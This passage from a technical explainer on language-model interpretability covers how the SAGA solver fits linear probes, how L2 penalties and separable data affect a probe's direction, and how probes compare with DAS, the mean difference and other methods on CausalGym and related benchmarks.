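The expression in brackets in step 3 is an unbiased estimate of the full gradient of the loss, meaning that it is correct on average over the random draw. This is because the average of gⱼ′ over all j is the full gradient at the current weights, and the average of gⱼ is ḡ, which cancels the ḡ at the end.

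Plain stochastic gradient descent also gives an unbiased gradient estimate, but SAGA's estimate stops fluctuating as the weights converge. The new gradient for each example approaches the stored one, so the difference gⱼ′ − gⱼ goes to zero and leaves ḡ, which doesn't depend on j. At the minimum, every draw produces the same step, and the penalty in step 5 exactly cancels it. The step size can therefore stay constant.

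Step 5 is called a proximal step because it finds weights near v that have a low penalty. For the L2 penalty r(u) = (λ/2)‖u‖², the result is v/(1 + γλ), so all weights shrink by the same factor. An L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, has a kink wherever a weight is zero, so it has no gradient there. The proximal step is still simple to compute. It moves each weight towards zero by γλ, and sets it to exactly zero if it was closer than that. SAGA can therefore fit a probe that uses only some of the activation's entries.

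Storing n full gradients would take as much memory as the training data. For a linear probe, the gradient for example i is the number −(1 − pᵢ)yᵢ times hᵢ, and hᵢ is already in the training data, so SAGA only has to store the number. For Pythia-70m, this means storing 400 numbers instead of the 204,800 needed for full gradients of the weights. With more than two classes, each class has its own multiplier for hᵢ. These multipliers add up to zero, so Defazio and colleagues store one fewer number per example than there are classes.

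### An update by hand

The table shows four activations with two entries each. The weights start at (0, 0) and there is no bias, so the probe initially gives both labels a probability of 0.5 for every activation. The stored number therefore starts at −0.5 for each singular example and 0.5 for each plural one.

| Example | Activation | Label | Stored number | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 1 (singular) | −0.5 | (−1, 0) |
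| 2 | (1, 1) | 1 (singular) | −0.5 | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| 3 | (0, −1) | −1 (plural) | 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −1 (plural) | 0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) |

The average gradient is (−0.5, −0.125). In the first update, the new gradient equals the stored one whichever example SAGA draws, so the two cancel and only the average remains. With γ = 1/3 and λ = 1, step 3 gives v = (0.167, 0.042). The penalty then divides v by 1 + γλ = 4/3, so the weights become (0.125, 0.031).

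The second update is a more typical one. If SAGA draws example 1, it goes like this:

1. The score is 2 × 0.125 = 0.25, and the probability of the correct label is 1/(1 + e^(−0.25)) = 0.562.
2. The new number is −(1 − 0.562) = −0.438, and the new gradient is −0.438 × (2, 0) = (−0.876, 0).
3. The estimate of the full gradient is (−0.876, 0) − (−1, 0) + (−0.5, −0.125) = (−0.376, −0.125).
4. Subtracting a third of this from the weights gives v = (0.250, 0.073).
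5. In the table, −0.438 replaces −0.5, and the average becomes (−0.469, −0.125).
6. Dividing v by 4/3 gives the new weights, (0.188, 0.055).

Before this update, the true gradient of the loss over all four examples was (−0.453, −0.119). SAGA's estimate was 0.08 away from it. Plain stochastic gradient descent would have used (−0.876, 0), which is 0.44 away, for the same amount of computation.

### How fast SAGA converges

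Defazio and colleagues prove that SAGA converges with step size γ = 1/(3L), where L bounds how quickly the gradient of any one example's loss can change as the weights move. For the logistic loss without a bias, L is a quarter of the squared length of the longest activation. In the example, the longest activation is (2, 0), so L = 4/4 = 1 and γ = 1/3.

The guarantee depends on how curved the loss is. If it is only convex, it may be almost flat in some directions, and the bound concerns the average w̄ of the weight vectors after each of the first k updates:

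E[F(w̄)] − F(w\*) ≤ (4n/k) · D

Here E is the expected value over the random draws, w\* is the minimum, and D is a constant that depends on the starting point. SAGA has to make twice as many updates to halve the bound.

If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some μ > 0 in every direction, the weights themselves approach the minimum at a geometric rate:

E‖wᵏ − w\*‖² ≤ (1 − min{1/(4n), μ/(3L)})ᵏ · D′

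where wᵏ is the weight vector after k updates and D′ is another constant. An L2 penalty makes the curvature at least λ in every direction except the bias, which it doesn't touch. The same step size works in both cases, so nobody has to know μ in advance.

The bound also shows when SAGA will be slow. If 1/(4n) is the smaller of the two terms, one pass through the data (n updates) multiplies the bound by about e^(−1/4), or 0.78, however many examples there are. A hundred passes then shrink it by a factor of about 70 billion. But if μ/(3L) is a hundred times smaller than 1/(4n), a hundred passes reduce the bound by only 22%. μ/(3L) becomes this small when the penalty is weak or some activation vectors are very long.

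SAGA is a small modification of an older algorithm, SAG, which divides the correction gⱼ′ − gⱼ by n. This division makes the gradient estimate fluctuate much less but also biases it. Defazio and colleagues suspect that the bias is why SAG's convergence proof is so complicated and why nobody had yet extended the theory to proximal steps. A related algorithm, SVRG, stores no table. It periodically computes the full gradient at a reference point and corrects each step using the drawn example's gradient at that point. SVRG needs two to three times as many gradient evaluations as SAGA for the same practical convergence, and the user has to choose how often to move the reference point. SAGA is the better fit for a linear probe because the table takes up almost no memory.

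### SAGA in scikit-learn

Arora and colleagues used the implementation in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. Its logistic regression offers six solvers, and SAGA has been one of them since version 0.19. The documentation page for scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* gives these defaults:

| Setting | Default | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `C` | 1.0 | inverse of the penalty's strength, so a smaller value means a stronger penalty |
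| `l1_ratio` | 0 | 0 for a pure L2 penalty, 1 for a pure L1 penalty, values in between for a mixture |
| `tol` | 0.0001 | tolerance for deciding that the solver has converged |
| `max_iter` | 100 | maximum number of iterations, which for SAGA are passes through the data |
| `solver` | `lbfgs` | the algorithm |

The function therefore fits a penalised probe by default. In the notation above, C = 1/(nλ), so with 400 examples the default corresponds to λ = 0.0025. The λ in CausalGym is presumably 1/C, so a value of 10⁴ there would be 25 on the scale used here. Papers don't all define λ the same way, so comparing their values requires knowing whether the loss is a sum or an average over the examples.

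The page also says that fast convergence with SAG and SAGA "is only guaranteed on features with approximately the same scale". A feature here is one entry of the activation. The step size 1/(3L) explains why. If one entry is around 100 in every activation and the other 511 are around 1, the squared length is about 10,500, compared with 511 for the other entries alone. That one entry makes SAGA's steps about 20 times smaller along all 512 entries.

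The usual remedy is to standardise each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The fitted weights then apply to the standardised entries, so each weight has to be divided by its entry's standard deviation before the vector is used for a swap in the original activations. Standardising also changes how strongly the penalty affects each weight, so the same penalty generally gives a different direction than it would on the raw activations.

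### A disagreement between solvers

In October 2019, a user of the library reported that SAGA and lbfgs, another of its solvers, sometimes predicted different labels for the same test examples (Presles, 2019, *logistic regression results are not stable between solvers*). The lbfgs solver uses recent full gradients to estimate the loss's curvature. Presles generated 200 artificial examples with 45 features each, standardised them, and split them ten times into training and test sets. He set C to a billion, which practically removes the penalty, and allowed up to 20 million iterations. Neither solver reached the iteration limit or gave a warning.

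The first suggestion on the mailing list was to scale the data, which Presles had already done. He then tried 400 examples, no penalty and a stricter tolerance, but the weights still differed. Roman Yurchak reproduced this and found that SAGA took 196,000 passes through the data. When he used a stronger penalty or more examples, the two solvers agreed to within a small tolerance.

In reply, Lemaître (2019) plotted the weights for all ten splits and found that SAGA had failed to converge on only one of them. The problem disappeared with 10,000 examples, and he concluded that SAGA was probably not meant for samples as small as the original one. Presles returned to the problem in January 2020, this time with 20 features. On one fit, lbfgs took 48 iterations and SAGA took 326,581.

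Andreas Mueller also replied, explaining why there had been no warning. The SAGA implementation stopped when the largest change in any weight became small enough. Small changes may mean that the weights are converging to a minimum, but they may also occur because the loss is nearly flat. Mueller thought the missing warning should count as a bug and recommended lbfgs for a sample of this size.

Presles had also run a different statistics package on the January data, and it stopped with an infinite loss and a singular-matrix error. Failures like this are typical when a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly. The participants didn't establish that this was the cause, but perfect separation would explain the observations, and it is normal for a probe on a language model's activations.

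### When the solver changes the direction

With an L2 penalty, the loss has exactly one minimum as long as both classes occur in the data, and every solver that converges finds it. (One of scikit-learn's solvers, `liblinear`, penalises the bias as well, which makes it a slightly different problem.)

Without a penalty, the result of the fit depends on whether the classes are separable, meaning that some w and β put every training example on the correct side. Separating them is usually easy because activations have so many entries. With 400 training examples and 512 weights, requiring w·hᵢ = yᵢ for every example gives 400 equations in 512 unknowns. These always have a solution if the activations are linearly independent, even when the labels are random. Only the two smallest Pythia models have activations with fewer entries (128 and 256) than there are training examples, and even there the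 classes may be separable because subject number is easy to read from the activations.

If w separates the classes, the unpenalised loss has no minimum. In the four-point example, w = (2, 1) puts all four points on the correct side and gives an average loss of 0.173. Doubling the weights to (4, 2) raises the probability the probe assigns to each correct label and lowers the loss to 0.064, and (8, 4) lowers it to 0.009. The loss approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it. The growing length wouldn't matter for a swap, but the direction keeps changing too.

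Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the direction ends up. For gradient descent with a sufficiently small constant step size, and from any starting point, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where the remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t. The vector ŵ is the shortest one for which yᵢ(ŵ·hᵢ) is at least 1 for every example. Its direction is the maximum-margin direction, the one that keeps the closest examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes.

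This happens because the gradient contains the factor 1 − pᵢ, which falls roughly exponentially as the score of a correctly classified example grows. Once the weights are large, only the examples nearest the boundary still contribute noticeably, so the weights grow along a combination of those examples' activations. In the four-point example, the nearest examples are the two plural points, and the maximum-margin direction is (2, 1).

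At the first step from zero, every example has the same factor of 0.5. With equally many examples per class, the step therefore points along the mean difference, which is the average singular activation minus the average plural one. In the example, this is the direction of (4, 1), 12.5° from the maximum-margin direction. If the fit runs forever, its direction converges to the maximum-margin direction. Moving example 1 further from the boundary would change the mean difference but not the maximum-margin direction.

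An unpenalised fit stops before the probe's direction reaches its limit, and even getting close can take very many steps. For almost all datasets, the distance between the direction after t steps and its limit shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million would therefore make the loss about a thousand times smaller but only halve the remaining error in the direction. Training accuracy doesn't help decide when to stop, because it reaches 100% long before the direction settles.

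Soudry and colleagues stress that the theorem is specific to plain gradient descent. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size separately for each weight, leads to a different solution. The proof doesn't cover SAGA either. SAGA's steps get closer to full gradient steps as the gradients in its table become more up to date, so it probably has the same limit, but in practice the tolerance or the iteration cap will usually end the fit well before it gets close to that limit. If gradient descent trains the bias term like any other weight, the limit maximises the margin with a penalty on the bias, which isn't quite the standard maximum-margin classifier.

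A very weak L2 penalty restores a unique minimum but doesn't solve the practical problem. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) notes that on separable data, logistic regression with a vanishing L2 penalty is equivalent to the maximum-margin classifier. The direction is then well defined, but a tiny λ guarantees only a tiny curvature, so SAGA may need an enormous number of passes to find it. Presles had this problem with his C of a billion if his classes were separable. Comparing the directions from two solvers, or repeating the fit with a much stricter tolerance, is an easy way to check for it.

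The probes in CausalGym are unlikely to have this problem, because their penalties were strong. SAGA was mostly a convenient choice. Arora and colleagues don't explain why they chose it, but while tuning their probes they also tried an L1 penalty and a mixture of L1 and L2, and SAGA is the only scikit-learn solver that supports the mixture. The best setting used L2 alone, which lbfgs also supports, and with only 400 examples SAGA's fast updates save little time.

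Other researchers who fit their probes with scikit-learn and don't name a solver most likely used lbfgs, the default since version 0.22. The choice of solver rarely matters for a penalised probe, as long as the solver converged. But if the probe is unpenalised, its direction also depends on the solver, the tolerance and the number of iterations, so nobody can reproduce it without knowing all three.

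## Twenty-nine grammar tasks: the probe against other ways of finding a direction

CausalGym has 29 tasks, including number agreement with a prepositional phrase, on which the probe came close to full replacement. Four tasks concern agreement, and seven concern words such as "themselves" or "ever" that depend on a suitable earlier word in the sentence. The other 18 cover garden-path sentences (which readers tend to misread at first), unfinished clauses and long-distance dependencies. Arora and colleagues ran all 29 tasks on nine Pythia models and compared the probe with six other ways of choosing a direction.

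DAS had by far the largest effect, and the probe came second. This may not mean that DAS is better at finding features, because it can also make a model do things it would never normally do.

### Seven ways to choose a direction

Each method supplies one vector a, and everything else about the swap stays the same. In the table, μ₁ and μ₂ are the average training activations of the two classes. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activation's entries vary together within a class.

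| Method | Direction a | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | drawn at random | none |
| First principal component | the direction along which the activations vary most | activations |
| 2-means | difference between the centres of two clusters | activations |
| Mean difference | μ₁ − μ₂ | activations, labels |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) | activations, labels |
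| Linear probe | weights of a penalised logistic regression | activations, labels |
| DAS | the direction that makes the source answers most probable after a swap | sentence pairs, source answers, the model's output |

The first principal component is the unit vector a that maximises the sum of its squared dot products with the activations, after subtracting their mean. The 2-means algorithm splits the activations into two clusters that are as compact as possible. Neither method uses labels, so each finds the grammatical feature only if that feature dominates the variation in the activations.

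DAS starts from a random vector and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise

−log p\*(y_s), added up over the training pairs,

where p\* is the probability after a swap along a, and y_s is the source answer. The model's own weights stay fixed. Each step uses four pairs, so DAS goes through the 400 training pairs once in 100 steps. No other method in the comparison uses the model's output.

### Results across models and tasks

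The table shows the log odds-ratios, again from the best slot in each layer, averaged over layers and all 29 tasks. It includes full replacement of the activation for comparison.

| Model | DAS | Full replacement | Probe | Mean difference | 2-means | Principal component | LDA | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14m | 3.94 | 1.40 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 31m | 5.82 | 2.44 | 2.22 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
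| 70m | 7.60 | 2.81 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 160m | 7.93 | 3.17 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 1.29 | 1.26 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 410m | 10.24 | 4.16 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 2.19 | 2.15 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 1b | 10.74 | 4.23 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 2.13 | 2.07 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 1.4b | 9.58 | 4.11 | 3.48 | 3.06 | 2.02 | 1.96 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| 2.8b | 8.88 | 4.38 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 6.9b | 9.95 | 4.20 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 1.87 | 1.81 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

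The methods rank in the same order in every model. Their scores mostly rise with model size up to 410 million parameters, as does the models' average accuracy on the tasks, which goes from 62% to 86%. Above that size, accuracy and the probe's score both level off. In Pythia-1b, the probe's average score corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 39, compared with about 24 for the mean difference and about 46,000 for DAS.

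The averages hide large differences between tasks. Here are three of them in Pythia-1b:

| Sentence | Next word | DAS | Probe | Mean difference | Principal component | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the young man [did/ate] was | make / for | 15.56 | 5.59 | 1.62 | 0.25 | 6.04 |
| [No/The] consultant that has helped the taxi driver has | ever / never | 14.09 | 7.14 | 7.09 | 6.67 | 7.00 |
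| [While the/The] lawyers lost the plans | they / full stop | 20.00 | 2.87 | 4.84 | 4.85 | 6.17 |

The probe does very well on the sentences with "did" and "ate", where the mean difference has little effect. This task and a longer version of it account for about two fifths of the probe's average lead over the mean difference in this model. In the sentences about the consultant, the choice between "No" and "The" apparently causes so much of the variation that even the principal component, which is computed without labels, captures it.

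On the sentences about the lawyers, the probe has less than half the effect of full replacement, and the mean difference clearly beats the probe. It also beats the probe on the three other tasks about unfinished clauses. The mean difference and the principal component have almost the same score here, so they probably point in nearly the same direction. Training the probe to separate the classes must have moved it away from that direction.

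LDA is barely better than a random vector, even though it uses the same labels as the probe. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little within a class, which helps with classification but can make a swap ineffective. Suppose the two classes differ by 2 in one entry and by 0.2 in another, with variances of 1 and 0.01. Each difference is two standard deviations, so the entries are equally useful for telling the classes apart. LDA's vector is (2/1, 0.2/0.01) = (2, 20), and swapping along it moves the first entry by only 0.04 on average, or 2% of the distance. Swapping along the mean difference, (2, 0.2), moves it the whole way. If the later layers respond mainly to the first entry, swapping along LDA's vector has almost no effect on the model's output. The estimate of Σ is also poor in all but the two smallest models, because the activations have more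 entries than there are training examples.

### How one direction can outdo the whole activation

In Pythia-1b, swapping activations along the direction DAS finds has two and a half times the effect of replacing the entire activation. The gap is small on the six tasks about number, where DAS averages 5.2, full replacement 4.4 and the probe 4.3. It is larger on the six garden-path tasks, where DAS averages 14.7, full replacement 3.7 and the probe 2.8.

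One of the garden-path tasks uses sentences such as "While the students dressed the comedian who told bad jokes", with or without a comma after "dressed". The comma should make "was" more likely as the next word. Full replacement multiplies the odds by about 25 on this task, and DAS multiplies them by almost four billion.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let Δ = f(s) − f(b) be the difference between the source and base activations. Suppose the log odds of the source answer change linearly with the activation, with gradient g. Full replacement then changes the log odds by Δ·g, and a swap along a length-one vector a changes them by (Δ·a)(g·a). The largest possible value of this product is

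(‖Δ‖‖g‖ + Δ·g) / 2

and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between Δ and g. This value is never smaller than Δ·g. If Δ and g are 76° apart, it is about 2.6 times as large. Real models aren't linear, so the calculation doesn't explain the exact scores, but it shows that a single direction can easily beat full replacement.

Even if Δ and g are at right angles, so that full replacement does nothing, swapping along the best direction still changes the log odds by ‖Δ‖‖g‖/2. The component of that direction along Δ picks up a difference between the two sentences, and the component along g uses it to change the output. The swap in the tiny network worked this way. The training objective of DAS favors such directions, while the probe's does not.

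Pythia-14m is an example in a real model. It picks correctly between "ever" and "never" in only 41% of cases after "No consultant that the taxi driver has helped has" or the same words with "The" in place of "No". Full replacement and the probe both score 0.14 on this task, so there is little sign of a working mechanism, but DAS scores 5.07.

### Making the model choose between "dog" and "give"

Hewitt and Liang had used arbitrary labels to measure how much a probe could learn by itself. Arora and colleagues adapted the idea to interventions by replacing the correct answers with " dog" and " give". In the gender task, " he" becomes " dog" and " she" becomes " give". If a method can make the model follow this arbitrary rule, the same ability may account for part of its score on the real task.

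DAS trains a new direction for the control task. For the other methods, the training data contain the same two groups under new names, so the direction stays the same, though its sign may flip. Only the words in the log odds-ratio change. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task at each layer and slot. As before, the researchers then took the best slot in each layer and averaged over layers and tasks.

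| Selectivity | 14m | 31m | 70m | 160m | 410m | 1b | 1.4b | 2.8b | 6.9b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 1.84 | 2.75 | 2.87 | 2.93 | 3.96 | 3.34 | 2.99 | 2.57 | 2.48 |
| Probe, better of two | 1.38 | 2.63 | 2.86 | 3.27 | 4.20 | 4.24 | 4.08 | 4.15 | 3.79 |
| Probe, worse of two | – | – | – | 2.75 | 4.06 | 3.80 | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.27 |
| Mean difference | 1.24 | 2.03 | 2.15 | 2.34 | 3.33 | 3.09 | 3.21 | 3.31 | 2.85 |

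DAS loses most of its lead on this measure, and from 160 million parameters upward the probe is more selective. On the "ever" task with the consultant, DAS's score in Pythia-1b falls from 14.09 to 2.02. DAS can therefore make the model's choice between " dog" and " give" depend on whether the sentence began with "No" or "The", almost as strongly as it controls the real answers. Arora and colleagues conclude that access to the model's output during training explains much of DAS's advantage. They also found that DAS has an effect in an untrained copy of Pythia-1b.

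The probe's selectivity in Pythia-1b is 4.24, which is higher than its raw score of 3.66 because a control score can be negative. For example, if a swap raises the log odds of the real answer by 3 and lowers those of the control answer by 1, the selectivity is 3 − (−1) = 4.

The control words probably cause some of these negative scores, because " give" is a verb that fits some of the sentences. After "What the young man did was", "give" is as grammatical as "make", so swapping in "did" should raise the probability of both. If the control task counts " dog" as the answer for "did", the control score will be strongly negative. Arora and colleagues specify the word assignment only for the gender task, but the results fit this explanation. The probe's selectivity on this task is 11.38, about twice its raw score of 5.59, and full replacement has a selectivity of 12.31 and a raw score of 6.04.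 If the two control words were exchanged, both selectivities would probably be close to zero.

This affects the comparison with DAS, which trains on the control answers and so rarely gets a negative control score. Capping the probe's selectivity on each task at its raw score lowers its average on Pythia-1b from 4.24 to about 3.5, only slightly above DAS's 3.34. The control tasks are therefore good evidence that DAS's raw lead is inflated, but only weak evidence that the probe is better.

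The subtraction also doesn't divide DAS's score into a real part and an artificial part, because DAS fits a separate direction for each task. Its success with " dog" and " give" shows how well the search can do when there is no mechanism to find, but the direction it finds for "is" and "are" may still be the one the model uses.

For the six models above 70 million parameters, reporting the better of two probes slightly favours probing, because DAS had a single setting for all sizes. In Pythia-410m, the reported effect and selectivity come from different probes. The choice of probe changes the ranking only in Pythia-160m, where the other probe is less selective than DAS. In all six models, even the worse probe has a larger raw effect than the mean difference does.

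### Comparisons with other set-ups

Four other studies are relevant to this ranking. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) looked for directions that separate favourable from unfavourable reviews. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, described a search for a gender direction. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether interventions can change one fact about a city or person without changing the others. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, looked for the intermediate steps of tasks such as addition.

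| Study | Models | Kind of probe | What the swap replaces | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Pythia, 14m to 6.9b | one per layer and slot | one direction at one token | log odds-ratio, averaged over layers |
| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia-1.4b | one per layer, without a bias | one direction in one layer | share of answers that flip, in the best layer |
| Fabien | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | one per layer, for all tokens | one direction at every token | shift in the probability of a chosen word |
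| Huang and colleagues | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | adversarial, several directions | several directions at one token | one fact changes and the others stay, in the best layer |
| Mueller and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and two smaller models | none | a set of directions or entries at one token | output matches a predicted answer |

The sentiment study is the closest to CausalGym. Tigges and colleagues fitted their directions on the adjectives in made-up reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They swapped activations along these directions in made-up reviews with new adjectives. They also did this in phrases from real film reviews, where the model had to choose between "Positive" and "Negative".

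| Direction | Made-up reviews flipped (%) | Real reviews flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Linear probe | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| Mean difference | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| 2-means | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| Principal component | 72.7 | 12.3 |
| Random | 0.0 | 0.6 |

DAS again ranks first, followed by the probe and the mean difference, which are practically tied. Their similar results are unsurprising, since the probe and mean-difference directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99 in the first layer of GPT-2 small.

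The real reviews test DAS on answers it wasn't trained on. Its training rewarded words like "great" and "terrible", yet its direction also flipped "Positive" and "Negative" three times as often as the probe's. A direction that only pushed particular output words up or down would be unlikely to do this, although the two sets of words are related in meaning. DAS did overfit when it used three directions instead of one. It still flipped 95.5% of the made-up reviews, but only 39.4% of the real ones.

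Tigges and colleagues also used their directions to classify words in ordinary web text as positive or negative, with labels from GPT-4. The probe was the most accurate, at 89%, followed by DAS at 86% and the mean difference at 80%. They ran this test on GPT-2 small and the swaps on Pythia-1.4b, so the two rankings aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the idea that a direction that reads a feature well doesn't necessarily change it well.

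### When probing failed

Probes did much worse in Fabien's experiment. The training sentences followed patterns such as "She took" and "He took", which GPT-J should continue with "her" or "his". Swapping along the probe's direction worked almost as badly as swapping along the difference between the model's output vectors for "she" and "he". A method that trained a direction on the model's output, much as DAS does, succeeded and also generalised fairly well to French sentences.

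But access to the output can't be the whole explanation, because RLACE, a 2022 method that uses only labels and activations, worked nearly as well. It searches for the direction whose removal makes it hardest for a linear classifier to separate the classes. In follow-up experiments on models of several sizes, the mean difference came close to RLACE with a tiny fraction of the compute. Labels were therefore enough to find a usable gender direction in GPT-J's activations, but the probe failed to find it.

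The probe may have failed because of how it was set up. CausalGym fits a separate probe for each slot, but Fabien trained one probe on the activations at every token. The model may represent gender differently at "She" than at later words, and a single set of weights has to work for all of them. Fabien's plots showed several clusters of activations, and he suggested this might be why the probe did poorly. Fabien also doesn't mention a penalty on the weights. With 4,096 entries per activation and sentences from only five patterns, an unpenalised probe could separate the classes in many ways that have little to do with the model's computation. Plain probing worked better on GPT-2, a smaller model, so this set-up doesn't always fail.

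Fabien later became less enthusiastic about the output-trained method. It did much worse on ordinary web text with pronouns and names swapped, while removing the mean difference still worked reasonably well. Tigges and colleagues found the opposite on real reviews, so DAS-like methods can't be relied on to keep outperforming other methods outside the templates they were trained on.

### Penalising side effects

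The score in RAVEL includes some of the damage that the log odds-ratio misses. Suppose the model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and a method replaces the part of the "Paris" activation that it associates with the continent with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia", but after the same replacement the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". Huang and colleagues average the success rates for changing the chosen fact and preserving the others. Replacing the whole activation scores only about 40%, because it changes the other facts too.

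On a measure that penalises side effects, DAS scored 56.5% on entities that weren't in its training data and 57.3% on new prompts, compared with 48.8% and 50.9% for a probe. Plain DAS still had many side effects, since its training only rewards changing the chosen fact. Intervening on its directions for a city's continent changed the time zone 62% of the time. When Huang and colleagues also trained DAS to leave the other facts alone, its scores rose to 60.1% and 65.6%.

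The probe in RAVEL closely resembles RLACE. It searches for a set of directions to remove while a linear classifier tries to predict the fact from what is left. We can therefore infer little from its results about the weight vector of an ordinary probe, which could do better or worse.

MIB has no probe among its baselines. In its addition task, the model reads "17+25=", and the swap replaces the part of the activation thought to hold the carried one with the same part from "30+47=", where nothing is carried. If that part represents the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32, which isn't the answer to either sum. That change would be stronger evidence than a shift towards 77, the answer to the second sum. Averaged over layers, DAS succeeded 54% of the time in Llama 3.1, and the best selection of individual activation entries succeeded 47% of the time. In Gemma 2, the selected entries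 succeeded 33% of the time and DAS 31%.

DAS was the best method overall in MIB. Access to the model's output can't fully explain its lead, because most of the other methods had that access too. Mueller and colleagues also used the model's behaviour to choose among the individual entries, principal components and sparse autoencoder features.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition based on MIB, entries that used non-linear functions or small neural networks during training brought substantial improvements. Some of these intermediate steps may not lie along fixed directions. But a more flexible method also has more ways to force the right output, so its gains need the same kind of control that reduced DAS's lead in CausalGym.

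## Birth years in Llama-2: how the penalty on the weights changes the direction

In CausalGym, the linear probe had a larger effect than the mean difference in every Pythia model. In at least the three smallest models, this advantage depended on the L2 penalty. When Arora and colleagues fitted probes to those models without the penalty, the probes did worse than the mean difference in two and about as well in the third.

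### CausalGym's penalty search

On all 29 tasks, Arora and colleagues compared probes trained with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty, a mixture of the two, and no penalty. The table shows some of the log odds-ratios, all for probes with a bias term. The probe scores come from the development sentences, and the mean-difference scores come from the evaluation sentences.

| Direction | Pythia-14m | Pythia-31m | Pythia-70m |
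|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, no penalty | 0.85 | 1.77 | 1.72 |
| Probe, L2, λ = 1 | 1.09 | 2.03 | 1.87 |
| Probe, L2, λ = 10 | 1.18 | 2.22 | 2.08 |
| Probe, L2, λ = 100 | 1.15 | 2.26 | 2.38 |
| Probe, L2, λ = 1,000 | 1.07 | 2.11 | 2.70 |
| Probe, L2, λ = 10,000 | 1.05 | 1.90 | 2.57 |
| Probe, L1, λ = 1 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Probe, L1, λ = 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Probe, L1 and L2, λ = 1 | 0.89 | 1.42 | 1.12 |
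| Mean difference | 1.04 | 1.80 | 2.12 |

With the same sentences and labels, the best L2 penalty raises the score in Pythia-70m from 1.72 to 2.70. A swap along the unpenalised direction multiplies the odds by about 5.6, and a swap along the penalised one by about 15.

The L1 results also indicate how λ relates to scikit-learn's `C`, which Arora and colleagues don't say. If λ were `C` itself, λ = 1,000 would be a very weak penalty and should score about the same as no penalty. Instead, the score in Pythia-14m is 0.00, as it would be if every weight were zero. If λ is 1/`C`, an L1 penalty sets all the weights to zero once λ exceeds n/4 times the largest difference between the class means in any single entry. With 400 examples and λ = 1,000, this happens unless some entry differs by more than 10. The results therefore fit λ = 1/`C`, though they don't prove it. (The development version of scikit-learn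 replaces `C` with a setting named `alpha`, for which larger values mean stronger penalties.)

On that reading, λ = 1 is scikit-learn's default. In Pythia-70m it scores 1.87, less than the mean difference's 2.12, so someone who kept the default would have ranked the two methods in the opposite order for this model.

The L1 penalty probably does badly because it produces a direction that uses only a few of the activation's entries. Suppose the two classes differ by the same amount in each of 512 entries. A direction that weights ten of these entries equally and ignores the rest has a squared cosine of 10/512 with the class difference, so a swap moves the activation only about 2% of the way from one class to the other.

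Arora and colleagues did not explain why the L2 penalty helps, noting only that Hewitt and Liang had found that it also makes probes more selective. In the search, the best penalty strength λ rose from 10 to 100 to 1,000 as the activations went from 128 to 256 to 512 entries. Arora and colleagues roughly extrapolated this trend to the larger models and tried two values for each, from 10⁴ and 10⁵ for Pythia-160m up to 10⁶ and 10⁷ for Pythia-6.9b. A full search might have found better values, so CausalGym may understate what a probe can do in those six models.

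### Where a very strong penalty leads

A very strong L2 penalty turns a probe's direction into the mean difference. To see this, take the logistic loss summed over n examples, half from each class, and add (λ/2)‖w‖². At the minimum the gradient is zero, which means that

λw = Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) yᵢ hᵢ

where pᵢ is again the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero. With balanced classes the bias does too, so the probe becomes completely unsure and every pᵢ approaches ½. The sum then becomes half the singular activations minus half the plural ones. Each class has n/2 examples, so this is n/4 times the difference between the class means, and

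w ≈ (n/4λ)(μ₁ − μ₂)

The weights become tiny, but their length doesn't matter after rescaling, and their direction is that of the mean difference.

If a strong penalty turns the probe's direction towards the mean difference, the two should score about the same. At λ = 10,000 their scores are close in Pythia-14m (1.05 for the probe against 1.04) and fairly close in Pythia-31m (1.90 against 1.80). In Pythia-70m the probe still scores 2.57, well above the mean difference's 2.12, so the penalty is apparently not yet strong enough there. The choice between development and evaluation sentences makes little difference to such comparisons. Arora and colleagues measured the first principal component on both, and in the three models it scored 0.48, 0.86 and 1.18 on the development sentences and 0.48, 0.83 and 1.16 on the evaluation sentences.

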